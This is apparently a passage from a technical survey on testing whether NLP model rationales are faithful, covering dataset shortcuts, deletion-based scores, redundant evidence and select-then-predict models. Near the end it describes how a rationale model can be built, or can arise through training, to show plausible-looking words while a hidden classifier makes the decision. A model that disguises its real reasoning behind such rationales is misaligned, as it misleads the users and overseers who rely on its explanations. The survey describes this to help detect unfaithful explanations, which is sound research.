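Some of the drop may instead occur because the new evidence is often untrue, as when it states that Aristotle never visited Athens. A model that remembers otherwise could choose the wrong label for that reason, regardless of what it had learned about "did not". In either case, the model fails in the way that matters for a rationale, because its label doesn't depend on the evidence it was given.

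### The MultiRC audit

Shortcuts can also involve the document. Although the annotated evidence in MultiRC always has at least two sentences, Glockner and colleagues found that models that predicted the label from one sentence did almost as well as an ordinary BERT model that read the whole text. F1, averaged over the True and False labels, was 65.2 for the single-sentence models and 67.3 for BERT. Always predicting the more common label would score 36.3.

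With all the gold rationales removed from the validation texts, the best ordinary BERT still recognised 81.8% of the False answers but only 28.4% of the True ones.

The model rejected 81.8% of the False answers, but it also rejected 71.6% of the True ones, so the 81.8% is not evidence of a strong shortcut. The average of the two recalls is 55.1%, not much above the 50% that a model would get by always returning the same label. The experiment therefore shows a default more than a hidden source of knowledge. BERT returned True when something in the text seemed to support the answer, and False otherwise. The experiment ran an existing model on shortened texts, which Elazar and colleagues warn against, though a text with a few sentences missing is less strange than an empty one.

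The single-sentence models behaved similarly. When the best one correctly returned True, its chosen sentence belonged to the gold rationale 79.4% of the time, compared with 36.2% when it correctly returned False. A sentence displayed beside a False label may not have influenced the answer. Glockner and colleagues recommend adding questions that the text cannot answer, so that a model can't treat missing support as proof of falsehood.

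They then looked at what made a model return True and found that the sentences it chose shared many words with the proposed answer. For example, one question asks where Jenny and her friends fell asleep, and the proposed answer is "in the water". The model chose a sentence in which they put on bathing suits and "went to the water", and wrongly returned True.

To see how far word matching alone could go, the researchers built a classifier that understood nothing else. It gave each sentence s a score:

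r = 0.4 × (words shared with the question) + 1.0 × (words shared with the answer)

It took the highest-scoring sentence and passed only the two overlap counts to a logistic regression, which predicted True or False with an F1 of 58.1 on the test set.

Finally, they grouped the test items by how many of three single-sentence models labelled them correctly, and compared the word-overlap classifier with the ordinary BERT on each group.

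| Single-sentence models that were right | Items | F1, word overlap | F1, ordinary BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2,314 | 69.7 | 93.3 |
| Two | 1,114 | 45.2 | 65.7 |
| One | 779 | 37.5 | 43.9 |
| None | 641 | 28.8 | 11.8 |

BERT could read every sentence, but it succeeded and failed on the same items as models that used only one. If it had been combining sentences, it should have answered many of the 641 items in the last row correctly. Glockner and colleagues conclude that a high score on MultiRC does not indicate successful reasoning over several sentences.

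The table somewhat overstates the case. All the neural models started from the same pretrained BERT, so they would share some mistakes for reasons unrelated to single sentences. The items that three of them got wrong probably also include some mislabelled ones. An F1 of 11.8 is far worse than guessing, as expected when items are selected because similar models got them wrong. The word-overlap column is better evidence because that classifier is unrelated to BERT, and its score also falls from row to row.

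### A cue in the data and a model that uses it

A successful baseline shows that a cue exists, but not that a model trained on complete inputs relies on it. For a while, researchers often assumed that it showed both. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) objected with a thought experiment in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. A person who has to learn a task without the relevant context will use whatever cues remain. Given the full examples, the same person may learn to do the task properly, even though the cues are still there.

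They tested this on a RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI data. They picked examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly, because these were likely to contain cues. Then they rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis alone. In one case, they changed a girl walking an ox through a green field to a girl riding an ox across the Sahara, which turned the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" from a contradiction into an entailment.

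The model averaged about 73% accuracy across the six possible label changes, with 50 examples of each. Its accuracy was highest (90%) when contradictions became entailments and lowest (42%) when neutral examples became entailments. It had scored 91% on the normal test set, so the cues may still have lowered its accuracy. But a model that ignored premises could not have got most of these examples right. Srikanth and Rudinger recommend treating a strong baseline only as a warning that a model might be ignoring context.

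Baselines that see only the premise or only the hypothesis can also miss shortcuts. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. A with B meant entailment, for example, but A with F and C with B both meant contradiction. Neither word alone predicted the label, so these baselines could not beat chance, although a model that saw both words could get every label right using nothing else.

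They found a milder case in real data. On SNLI, a hypothesis-only BERT scored 70.1%, and adding only the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. With the extra word, BERT correctly labelled 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. For instance, with "camera" added, it labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because children near cameras in the training captions were usually smiling. A classifier also needs both texts to detect the word overlap in MultiRC.

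Changing the actual model's input and observing its label addresses both objections. Elazar and colleagues automate this by replacing the premise with one from another example, which almost always makes neutral the right answer, and counting how often the model drops its original answer of entailment or contradiction. On MultiNLI, models dropped it only 47% to 82% of the time, so many labels did not depend on the premise. Partial-input baselines were also strong on SQuAD2.0, a question-answering dataset, but the full models changed their answers at least 97% of the time, so the baselines alone would have been misleading about those models.

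This swap can miss models that rely on word overlap, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge. Two random texts seldom share many words, so such a model will change its answer and pass. The test also needs a label for "unrelated", which the two-label version of FEVER lacks. For that version, an evaluator would have to rewrite the evidence, as Schuster and colleagues did.

How heavily current models rely on a shortcut can depend on their training. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studied models that read the log of an AI agent's failed task and name the step that caused the failure. In one collection of 311 logs with artificially inserted errors, the agent's written reasoning stopped right at the faulty step in 310. Models fine-tuned on these labels were at least 99.7% accurate, while GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 58.8%. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning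 after the error without moving the error itself. The fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1 lost 4 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9, so only the fine-tuned models depended heavily on where the reasoning stopped.

### Finding and confirming shortcuts with UNMASK

The tests so far require someone to suspect a particular cue or part of the input. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search and follows it with an intervention. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI, partly because earlier work had established which shortcuts these models use.

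GPT-4o read small batches from 5,000 training examples, without their labels, and suggested surface patterns that might correlate with a label. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. One such pattern checks whether the hypothesis contains "never" or "no". GPT-4o produced 625 candidates, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172.

**Statistical replication.** The code runs on all 5,000 examples, which the researchers split into two parts. A pattern must be associated with a label in the first part, after a correction for testing many patterns at once, and again in the second. The odds of the label must also be at least 1.5 times as high with the pattern as without it (the odds ratio). Further filters remove patterns that appear in nearly every example or predict the label poorly, and the ten best go on to the next step.

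The next step, reliance screening, tests the trained model on examples that contain the pattern but whose correct label is not the one the pattern predicts, such as an entailed hypothesis containing "never". If the model predicts contradiction more often on these examples than on examples without the pattern, it may be relying on the word. All ten patterns passed for both models, so this step excluded none of them.

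**Verified minimal edits.** Passing is not proof, because examples with "never" may differ from the rest in other ways. GPT-4o therefore rewrites each example with as few changes as possible to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.

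**Paired probability shift.** For each original x and its edited version x′, the researchers calculate how the model's probability for the suspect label y changes:

Δp = p(y | x′) − p(y | x)

They count a shortcut as confirmed if the average drop is more than 3 percentage points and is statistically significant (p < 0.01).

By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. The table gives five of them.

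| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average shift on BERT, in points | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
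| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The pattern with the strongest correlation was the only one that failed on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses the pattern. That is true in general, but this result is weak evidence for it. The average shift on BERT was as large as for some confirmed patterns, and the test had only 27 pairs of examples, too few to detect a shift of that size reliably, so it is safer to call the pattern "not confirmed". RoBERTa's result for the fourth pattern is more convincing, because 78 pairs showed practically no shift.

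The confirmed results depend on the edits preserving the label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the edited inference examples and judged that 45 clearly preserved it. If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral example, even a perfect model would lose up to ten points of average probability for contradiction, about the size of the effects in the table. The five doubtful edits were subtle, such as "never" becoming "rarely", and on a lenient reading all 50 were acceptable. Anyone using the method should still have people check the edits for each pattern. The whole run costs under $10 in model fees, which leaves money for this checking. Ravuru and Srivastava caution that GPT-4o removes overlapping patterns together, so a shift can exceed the contribution of any one of them.

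On film reviews, UNMASK confirmed no shortcuts. Its search found words such as "terrible" and "superb", with odds ratios averaging about five. The researchers could test five of these patterns on one dataset, where the average shift was about 0.3 percentage points, and eight on another, where it was about 0.7. No pattern had a statistically significant effect. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, since such words express the opinion that the label records. The edits had to preserve that opinion, so they presumably replaced "terrible" with another negative word. The result means that BERT did not depend on those particular words, but it doesn't rule out cues that nobody proposed, such as the word "horror". UNMASK can find only patterns that fit in a line of code, which excludes most differences of topic and style.

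### What a shortcut means for a rationale that never shows it

A rationale can contain only text that the method can select. In fact checking, that usually means sentences from the document, so a cue in the claim will never appear. Glockner and colleagues let their model choose no sentence, but it rarely did so on FEVER. Its F1 nevertheless fell from 90.1 on the ordinary test set to 65.1 on Schuster and colleagues' new pairs. The claim's wording probably still influenced many labels, even when the rationale showed a sentence from the document.

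An excerpt cannot show some other shortcuts because they are not located in the text. Word overlap, for example, is a relation between two texts. The excerpt may include the matching words, but a reader will take them as evidence because of their meaning. When a model returns False because it found no support, no sentence is the basis for that answer, and the system displays one only because it has to.

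Once an intervention has confirmed that a model uses a shortcut, a convincing rationale from that model needs a separate check before anyone relies on it. For the Crawford claim, the evaluator would rewrite both marriage sentences to say that she married twice and change nothing else, since rewriting only one would make the document contradict itself. If the label stays SUPPORTS, the facts in those sentences did not decide it, and showing users the count sentence as the rationale misleads them. If the label changes to REFUTES, the model responded to the evidence, although it may have used the sentence that the system didn't report.

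## Testing a rationale by deleting and keeping sentences

Rewriting both marriage sentences shows whether a model responds to the evidence at all. To test whether it depends on the sentence the system reported, testers usually delete that sentence, or delete everything else, and run the model again. Checking only whether the label changes gives a yes-or-no result, so DeYoung and colleagues measure how far the probability of the model's original label falls.

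Let p(c, D) be the probability that the model gives, for claim c and document D, to the label it chose on the full document. A rationale R then has two scores:

comprehensiveness = p(c, D) − p(c, D without R)

sufficiency = p(c, D) − p(c, R)

A good rationale has a high comprehensiveness score, because the model loses confidence without it. It also has a low sufficiency score, because the model loses little confidence when given only the rationale. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since perfectly sufficient text scores 0. Either score can be negative. For instance, if a document contains a misleading sentence, the model may be more confident with the rationale alone than with the full document.

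Many explanation methods give every word an importance score instead of picking a passage. DeYoung and colleagues evaluate these methods by treating the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and then 50% of the words as the rationale and averaging the results. In 2019 they compared three methods on a BERT-based model trained on FEVER.

| How the method ranked the words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
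| LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Gradients | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| Attention weights | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Random order | 0.034 | 0.122 |

Attention weights, which determine how strongly a model draws on each word while it processes the others, did no better here than chance at identifying which words mattered. In the random row, keeping only a random selection of words led to an average drop of about 0.12, which is very little for a task that should depend on one or two sentences. This fits the finding that the labels of FEVER claims can often be predicted from the claims alone.

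These scores can rank methods applied to the same model, but a low score is hard to interpret on its own because LIME may have missed important words, or the document may have contained the same evidence twice.

### Five models and one reported sentence

Suppose a system reports the count sentence (A) as its rationale for the Crawford claim. The divorce sentence (B) also proves the claim, and the sentence about her death in 1977 (C) is a shortcut. Five hypothetical models could have produced the label. Each gives SUPPORTS a probability of 0.95 when what it relies on is present and 0.50 otherwise, so all five return 0.95 for the full document. The last three columns show how much each model's probability drops in a test.

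| Model | Relies on | Delete A | Keep only A | Delete A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-only | A | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Either-or | A or B | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Shortcut | C | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Claim-only | The wording of the claim | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | B, or A if B is missing | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

The "Delete A" column shows the comprehensiveness score of the reported sentence, and the "Keep only A" column shows its sufficiency score. These scores are correctly ideal for the count-only model and the worst possible for the shortcut model.

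The either-or model and the claim-only model each score 0 on both tests, even though the first can prove the claim from the reported sentence and the second ignores the document. A tester can tell them apart only by deleting A and B together, but has no reason to try this without knowing that B is a second proof.

Even deleting both A and B would fail as a test if the document contained a third sentence that was sufficient evidence on its own. The tester should therefore start by deleting all the evidence sets that annotators have found, then try smaller deletions. A twelve-sentence FEVER document has 4,096 possible combinations of kept and deleted sentences, few enough to run them all, but a forty-sentence document has over a trillion.

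### Measuring redundancy between two sentences

The interaction between two sentences puts a number on their redundancy:

interaction = p(A and B) − p(A without B) − p(B without A) + p(neither)

The rest of the document stays in place throughout. For the either-or model, the interaction is 0.95 − 0.95 − 0.95 + 0.50 = −0.45. Regrouping the terms explains the sign:

interaction = [p(A and B) − p(B without A)] − [p(A without B) − p(neither)]

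The first bracket is the amount A adds when B is present (0), and the second is the amount it adds when B is absent (0.45). A negative interaction means that A adds less when B is present, as redundant evidence does.

The interaction is positive when the model can verify a claim only with both sentences together. For the claim about the Rodney King riots, such a model gives 0.95 − 0.50 − 0.50 + 0.50 = 0.45. A score of 0 is ambiguous because the count-only, shortcut and claim-only models all produce it. When a claim has three separate proofs, every pair also scores 0, because the third proof keeps the probability at 0.95 even when the other two are deleted.

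A model that draws on both sentences at once can also produce a negative interaction, because once the first sentence has brought the probability close to 1, the second has little room to raise it. Suppose a model adds up evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which has no upper limit. It starts at 0 and adds 3 for each marriage sentence. Its probability is 0.50 with neither sentence, 0.953 with one and 0.998 with both, which gives an interaction of −0.41, almost the same as the either-or model's. In log-odds, the adding model's interaction is 6 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 0, while the either-or model's is −2.9. It is therefore safer to compute the interaction in log-odds as well before concluding that a model treats two sentences as interchangeable.

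### Which of two redundant sentences the model used

The backup model uses the divorce sentence (B) if it is present and the count sentence (A) only if B is missing. On the full document it uses B, so a system that reports A is wrong. But the backup model and the either-or model both return 0.95 whenever A or B remains and 0.50 otherwise. Because their outputs match on all 4,096 combinations of kept and deleted sentences, deleting sentences cannot show which one the model used.

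Philosophers of causation know this problem well. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies it to neural networks, using an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so removing one rock at a time reveals no cause. This is called overdetermination, and the either-or model is an example. If Suzy's rock instead arrives first, Billy's does nothing, though it would have broken the bottle a moment later if hers had missed. This is called preemption, and it is how the backup model works.

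Mueller expects a simple removal test to find the first cause in a case of preemption and to miss only the backup. This expectation holds if the backup is a weaker substitute. In the table, A replaces B perfectly, so the test misses both.

A tester can distinguish the two models by making the sentences conflict. The tester first changes B to describe two marriages, without changing A. The backup model should switch to REFUTES because it follows B, while the either-or model can still predict SUPPORTS from A. The tester then restores B and changes A to "two", and the backup model should stay with SUPPORTS. A model that reads A first would show the opposite pattern.

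This test has a weakness, because a model may treat contradictory sentences differently from sentences that agree. Allchin (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, gave older open models lists of short facts, such as a code belonging to a name, in which later sentences updated earlier ones. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 chose the latest value in 99% of cases, and the 7-billion-parameter version did so in 96%. They had evidently learned a rule about order, which doesn't show which of two agreeing sentences they would use. Gemma-2-9B was right only about 55% of the time, but always right when Allchin hid everything except the current fact, so the contradiction itself had caused its errors. A tester should at least repeat the conflict test with the sentences in the opposite order.

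The other option is to look inthe network itself. In activation patching, researchers record one component's activity while the model runs on a slightly different input, then copy that activity into a run on the original input and see whether the output changes. For the Crawford claim, they could take the activity from a document in which B describes two marriages. If copying it turns SUPPORTS into REFUTES, the component carries information from B that can decide the label. But the patch creates the same conflict inside the network that the edit creates in the text, so the same doubt applies.

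Redundancy inside the network also complicates testing. Mueller points to earlier work on "backup heads", components that take over when researchers disable another, and argues that testing components one at a time will miss some of them. Mueller suggests disabling components where they are active, activating them where they are normally inactive, and searching over groups of components. The problem may be smaller in practice. Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and notes that components usually add to each other's effects, so each makes some measurable difference.

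Tracing influence step by step can also mislead. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. But the boulder did not cause the hiker's survival, because the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, B may change a component that affects the label, yet make no difference to the label itself. Mueller expects such cases to be common in neural networks because so many paths run in parallel.

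Reading attention weights on the untouched document avoids artificial conflicts, but attention to a sentence doesn't show that the answer depends on it. Allchin tested this on small models trained to look up values in 32 blocks of text, where several blocks gave a value for the same key and only the last was valid. The blocks that together received 90% of the attention included an outdated one in every example, for all five models. Reaching 90% took 13 to 15 blocks, although about 1.5 were enough to preserve the answer.

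Larger models showed the same mismatch. In three models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that handled updated facts well, hiding the current fact always changed the answer, but an outdated fact received more attention than the current one in 43% to 72% of cases. Part of this came from the models' tendency to attend to whatever comes first in the text. Excluding cases where an outdated fact came first reduced the range to 29% to 65%.

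### Searching for every sufficient set

Even if a tester can't learn which sentence the model used, it helps to know all the sentences it could have used. The masking method of Carter and colleagues looks for "sufficient input subsets", which are groups of words that each keep the model's score at or above a threshold τ.

The search may miss a smaller part of a group that would be enough on its own, because it checks that no single word can be removed but doesn't check every smaller combination. It continues masking after the score first falls below τ, because the score can later rise back to τ and lead to a smaller group. If a tester masks whole sentences, the first pass through a twelve-sentence document takes 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 model runs. Later passes take fewer because the method sets aside the sentences it has already found.

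Carter and colleagues prove that the method returns every group when the model works like a logical OR over separate groups. It would return A and B for both the either-or model and the backup model, since the two respond identically. In 2018 experiments on beer reviews, they compared two small neural networks of similar accuracy. The groups that sufficed for one network usually did not suffice for the other, so a list of sufficient sets is specific to one model and can't replace an annotation of the document.

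The method misses sets that overlap. In the paragraph about Pushkin, sentences 1 and 2 together answer the question, and so do sentences 2 and 4. After the search finds the first pair, it sets sentence 2 aside. Sentence 4 is not enough alone, so the search stops with one set instead of two.

Carter and colleagues accept this limitation because the full list can be very long. Suppose a film review contains nine equally positive phrases and the model needs any five of them to return a positive label. There are 126 ways to choose five from nine, and each is a minimal sufficient set. The search returns only one, because the four remaining phrases are too few to form another. No minimal set can contain another, so the total is at most the number of ways to choose half the sentences, which is 924 for twelve sentences and about 138 billion for forty.

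Researchers can also search directly for the words with the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared ways of doing this on six text datasets. Given the same computing budget, only their own method, which runs several local searches in parallel, consistently did better than a random search. The others, including LIME, did not. A rationale from such a search will have good scores because the search selected it for them, so the scores are no longer independent evidence that the method is faithful.

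Allchin used small models to test how redundancy affects these searches when the right answer is known. Allchin planted one, two or four identical copies of the block that held the answer. One method hid each block in turn and ranked the blocks by how much damage this caused. The other kept only one block at a time and collected every block that preserved the answer. Allchin then measured the overlap between results from models with different random starting points, dividing the number of blocks in both results by the number in either.

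| Copies of the answer | Overlap, ranking by single deletions | Overlap, blocks that suffice alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

With several copies, hiding any one changed nothing, so the ranking became close to arbitrary, while the collection of blocks that each suffice became more stable. Both trends are partly arithmetic. The ranking had a fixed length, so it included irrelevant blocks even when there was only one copy, and one incorrect block reduces the overlap less when it appears with four correct ones. Still, the collection included a correct sufficient set in more than 99% of examples and matched the full list of copies in 70% to 82%.

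Allchin combined the two approaches into a procedure that a tester could adapt. It hides each block and keeps those whose absence clearly lowers the probability of the answer. If there are none, it looks for blocks that are each enough to produce the answer alone. The procedure recovered exactly the right blocks in 87% of examples. In fact checking, the tester would have to try an empty document first. A model that uses only the claim returns the same label whichever sentence it is given, so the procedure would list the whole document as evidence.

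The procedure failed when each chain of evidence needed several blocks. Allchin built texts with two separate chains of three blocks, either of which led to the answer. Four models answered 82% to 100% of the questions, and at least 99% when given only one complete chain. But the procedure found a complete chain in at most 7% of examples for any model, and a search that added blocks until the answer returned found one in at most 11%. Hiding one block didn't change the answer because the other chain was intact. Keeping only the last block of a chain was often enough to get the answer, because that block contained it and the model copied the only value shown.

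That last block is sufficient for the model in the same way as the semicolon in a selector's private code, because the model returns the right answer without the reasoning that would justify it. The deletion created the shortcut that the test found, so the block may not play the same role in the full text, where the model has many other values to choose from.

### Shortened inputs are unlike the training data

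Deletion tests run an existing model on shortened inputs, so they too may measure its reaction to unfamiliar text. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the prediction stayed the same. In one example, a question-answering model was given a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla, and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

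"Did" is an excellent rationale by the sufficiency score, but human F1 fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on the shortened questions. Crowd workers had almost no preference between these and questions shortened at random. The models predate BERT, and Feng and colleagues removed words, which leaves broken language. Deleting whole sentences keeps the text readable, though it can remove the name that a later "she" refers to.

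A common complaint about such tests was that nobody could tell whether a model lost confidence because information was missing or because the input looked odd. Hase and colleagues reply that, for one trained model, removing the words clearly caused the change in probability. In their view, the problem is that the new probability depends on factors unrelated to what the model learned from its data.

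One example is a BERT model trained to judge single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a tester replaces it with a placeholder and subtracts the model's new probability from its original one. A lone placeholder never appeared in training, so the model's output for it depends mostly on the random starting weights and the model's settings. Every importance score is therefore a difference from an arbitrary number, though users assume it reflects what the model learned.

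The same applies to the 0.50 in the table of five models, which is the score assumed for a model with no evidence either way. A real model might return 0.80 for an empty document, and the same model trained from another random start might return 0.30. Training several copies and repeating the deletions would show how much of a score is due to chance.

To make shortened inputs familiar to the model, Hase and colleagues add a copy of every training example that keeps the original label and a random 5% to 50% of the words. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by only 0.7 points on average over the six datasets, and the models became much more robust to missing words. However, the resulting explanations apply to the retrained model, not to one already in use. The added copies also cause a problem when labels should depend on specific evidence. Many shortened copies of the Crawford document would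 lack both marriage sentences but still carry the label SUPPORTS, which rewards the model for predicting the label from other text.

Feng and colleagues instead fine-tuned each model to be as uncertain as possible on shortened versions of all the training examples. Accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed, and shortening now stopped at about five words on average for the question-answering model, up from two. This aim is better suited to testing whether a model needs its evidence, because a model without evidence should be unsure. Training could combine the two ideas by rewarding confidence when the text is sufficient and uncertainty when it is not.

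When a model can't be retrained, a simple precaution is to remove text in more than one way and check whether the results agree. Allchin tried blocking the model's attention to the unwanted facts, which left every word in its original position, and overwriting them with made-up facts of the same length. Results were nearly identical for Qwen2.5-3B and Yi-1.5-9B. But for Gemma-2-9B on updated facts, accuracy using the facts a trained selector had kept was 99% with blocking and 73% with overwriting, because the made-up facts distracted the model. A tester who used only one method would have misjudged how useful the kept facts were.

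Explanations can also be tested without deleting text. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, gave multilingual models the same sentence pair in English and in another language, and checked whether an explanation method highlighted matching words. Translations are natural text, so this avoids strange inputs. The best method, which multiplies each word's representation by its gradient, reached an average correlation of 0.72. LIME reached only 0.04, although it had done best in DeYoung and colleagues' deletion tests.

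The models and tasks differed, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they show how much the choice of test matters. Agreement across languages is also an unreliable test of faithfulness when evidence is redundant. If a model used the count sentence in English and the divorce sentence in German, a method that correctly reported each one would look unfaithful.

### The text around the rationale also affects the score

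A sufficiency score is the model's probability for a label given the full document minus its probability given the rationale alone, so it also depends on the words outside the rationale. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) gives the example of a film review in which the marked words "the greatest family-oriented" are more positive alone than in the full sentence. The score is negative because the surrounding words lowered the probability of the positive label. In another text, the surrounding words might add evidence for the label and raise the score, even if the marked words were just as strong.

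Kamp and colleagues tested on six datasets whether the score measures how informative a human-marked rationale is. If it did, they reasoned, low scores should go with correct predictions, and low-scoring rationales should be the most useful for training. With four small language models, they found no consistent relationship, and often the reverse. When they trained BERT on argument texts with the rationales as an extra guide, its accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of texts with the highest scores than on the tenth with the lowest. They concluded that the score mainly captures the influence of the context, and renamed it "contextual impact".

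The calculation itself causes part of that reversal. Kamp and colleagues used the probability of the correct label, so a score can be high only if the model gave that label a high probability on the full text, which usually means it predicted correctly. DeYoung and colleagues use the label the model chose, which avoids this problem. With ModernBERT, a newer model, the gap between the top and bottom tenths almost disappeared on one task and reversed on another.

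A score calculated as the difference between two probabilities doesn't show how high either one was. A score of 0 can mean that the probability was 0.95 with both the full text and the rationale alone, or 0.55 with both. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by reporting four probabilities: for the full document, the rationale alone, the document without the rationale, and no document at all.

### Tasks that allow no fully sufficient explanation

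Deletion tests only measure the effect of removing text. Weinbauer and colleagues use a stricter definition of "sufficient" that also covers added text, and they show that the task itself can make this definition impossible to meet. If one complete input occurs inside another with a different label, as "great" does in "not great", then neither the shorter input nor any excerpt from it can be sufficient, because the longer input contains all of its text. They call the shorter input a co-bound and prove that a fully sufficient explanation exists for every input exactly when there are no co-bounds.

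This differs from the objection about unfamiliar inputs because both texts can be ordinary members of the dataset. Weinbauer and colleagues found co-bounds in nine of ten datasets. Only SST-2, a collection of film reviews, contained ordinary language, and 21% of its entries were co-bounds. SST-2 includes many sentence fragments as separate entries, which makes overlaps much more common than they would be among complete reviews. The other nine datasets contained molecules, proteins and peptides, so the study shows that the obstacle exists but not how common it is in fact checking.

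Their analysis also identifies labels for which keeping only the rationale is an uninformative test. If removing text can never take an input out of a class, every excerpt of an input in that class, even an empty one, keeps the label. The BERT model that Glockner and colleagues trained on MultiRC came close to this with the label False, which it returned when it detected no support for an answer. Removing sentences seldom creates support, so almost any sentence would pass as sufficient for False. In such cases, a tester can learn more by adding text that should change the label.

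Adding text is useful for other labels too. Weinbauer and colleagues analyse a softer measure, the proportion of inputs containing an excerpt that receive the same label as the original. No explanation method can score higher on a given input than

1 − (share of the dataset that contains the whole input and has a different label)

The lowest such ceiling in SST-2 was 86%, presumably for a very short fragment. A tester can estimate the same proportion for a reported sentence by placing it in other documents. For the count sentence, these might include documents that call it a myth, correct it later or attribute it to an unreliable source. If the model returns SUPPORTS for all of them, it is probably matching the sentence to the claim regardless of what the document says about it.

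## Testing models that select text first and predict from it alone

In a select-then-predict model, the predictor receives only the text that the selector kept, which seems to avoid the ambiguity that redundant evidence causes in deletion tests. If the selector passes on only the count sentence, the predictor cannot have used the divorce sentence. But the selector read the whole document, so the divorce sentence may still have influenced what it selected.

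### What the design guarantees

In the 2016 model by Lei and colleagues, the selector calculates a probability of keeping each word. During training it draws a selection z at random from these probabilities, with 1 for each word it keeps and 0 for each word it drops. Multiplying the text x by z blanks out the dropped words, and the predictor labels what remains:

label = predictor(z · x)

The two parts share one cost, which adds the prediction error to penalties for long or broken-up selections. Neural networks usually learn through many tiny adjustments that each lower the cost a little, but a selector cannot keep a word slightly more. Lei and colleagues therefore sampled selections and estimated the gradient for the selector's parameters θ by averaging

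cost(z) × ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ

Moving θ against this gradient makes low-cost selections more likely.

In tests on beer reviews, 96.3% of the words the selector kept for predicting a beer's appearance rating came from sentences that people had marked as being about appearance. An attention-based model that kept about as many words reached 80.6%.

The predictor receives a blank in place of each dropped word, so a dropped word can't affect the label as long as the selection stays the same. But the selector computes z from the whole text, so editing a dropped sentence can change what the selector keeps, and therefore the label. For the Crawford claim, rewriting the divorce sentence could make the selector choose a different sentence, even though the predictor never receives the divorce sentence.

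### How a selector can pass on its own decision

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how this can make a rationale worthless. A selector keeps only the first word of texts with one label and only the last word of texts with the other. The predictor can then get every label right by checking where the word stood. The joint loss is very low because the predictions are correct and the rationale is as short as possible, but the word doesn't explain the label. Yu, Chang and colleagues call this degeneration.

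Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, describe how someone could build such a model deliberately:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full reviews.
2. Make a selector that runs this classifier, then keeps the first word if the result is positive and the first two words if it is negative.
3. Train a predictor to reproduce the classifier's result from the kept words.

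The finished model can be as accurate as the ordinary classifier because the classifier makes all of the model's decisions. To disguise this, the selector could keep the three most positive or the three most negative words, depending on the classifier's result, and a reader would find those words reasonable. Training a single network to imitate the classifier and selector together would remove the last visible trace of the classifier's role. Zheng and colleagues conclude that accepting a rationale without understanding why the selector chose it is no better than accepting an unexplained prediction.

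Joint training can produce the same arrangement by accident, because it favors anything that lowers the loss. Yu and colleagues saw this when they also gave a selector the label that an ordinary classifier had predicted from the full text. When the selector kept a tenth of each beer review, the model's accuracy was 87.1%, compared with 82.1% for the standard design and 87.6% for a classifier that read everything. But only 68.4% of the kept words matched the human marking, down from 86.1% for the standard design. From a passage that called a beer "pretty gross" and likened it to swamp water, the selector kept a full stop, the word "looks" and two instances of "no".

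Their remedy is a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the dropped words. The selector pays an extra cost if this network does too well:

extra cost = max(0, Lₚ − L꜀ + h)

Here Lₚ is the predictor's loss, L꜀ is the complement predictor's loss, and h is a margin. The penalty is zero when the loss from the dropped words exceeds the loss from the kept words by at least h. With this penalty, the match with human marking recovered to 85.7%, and accuracy fell by only about a point.

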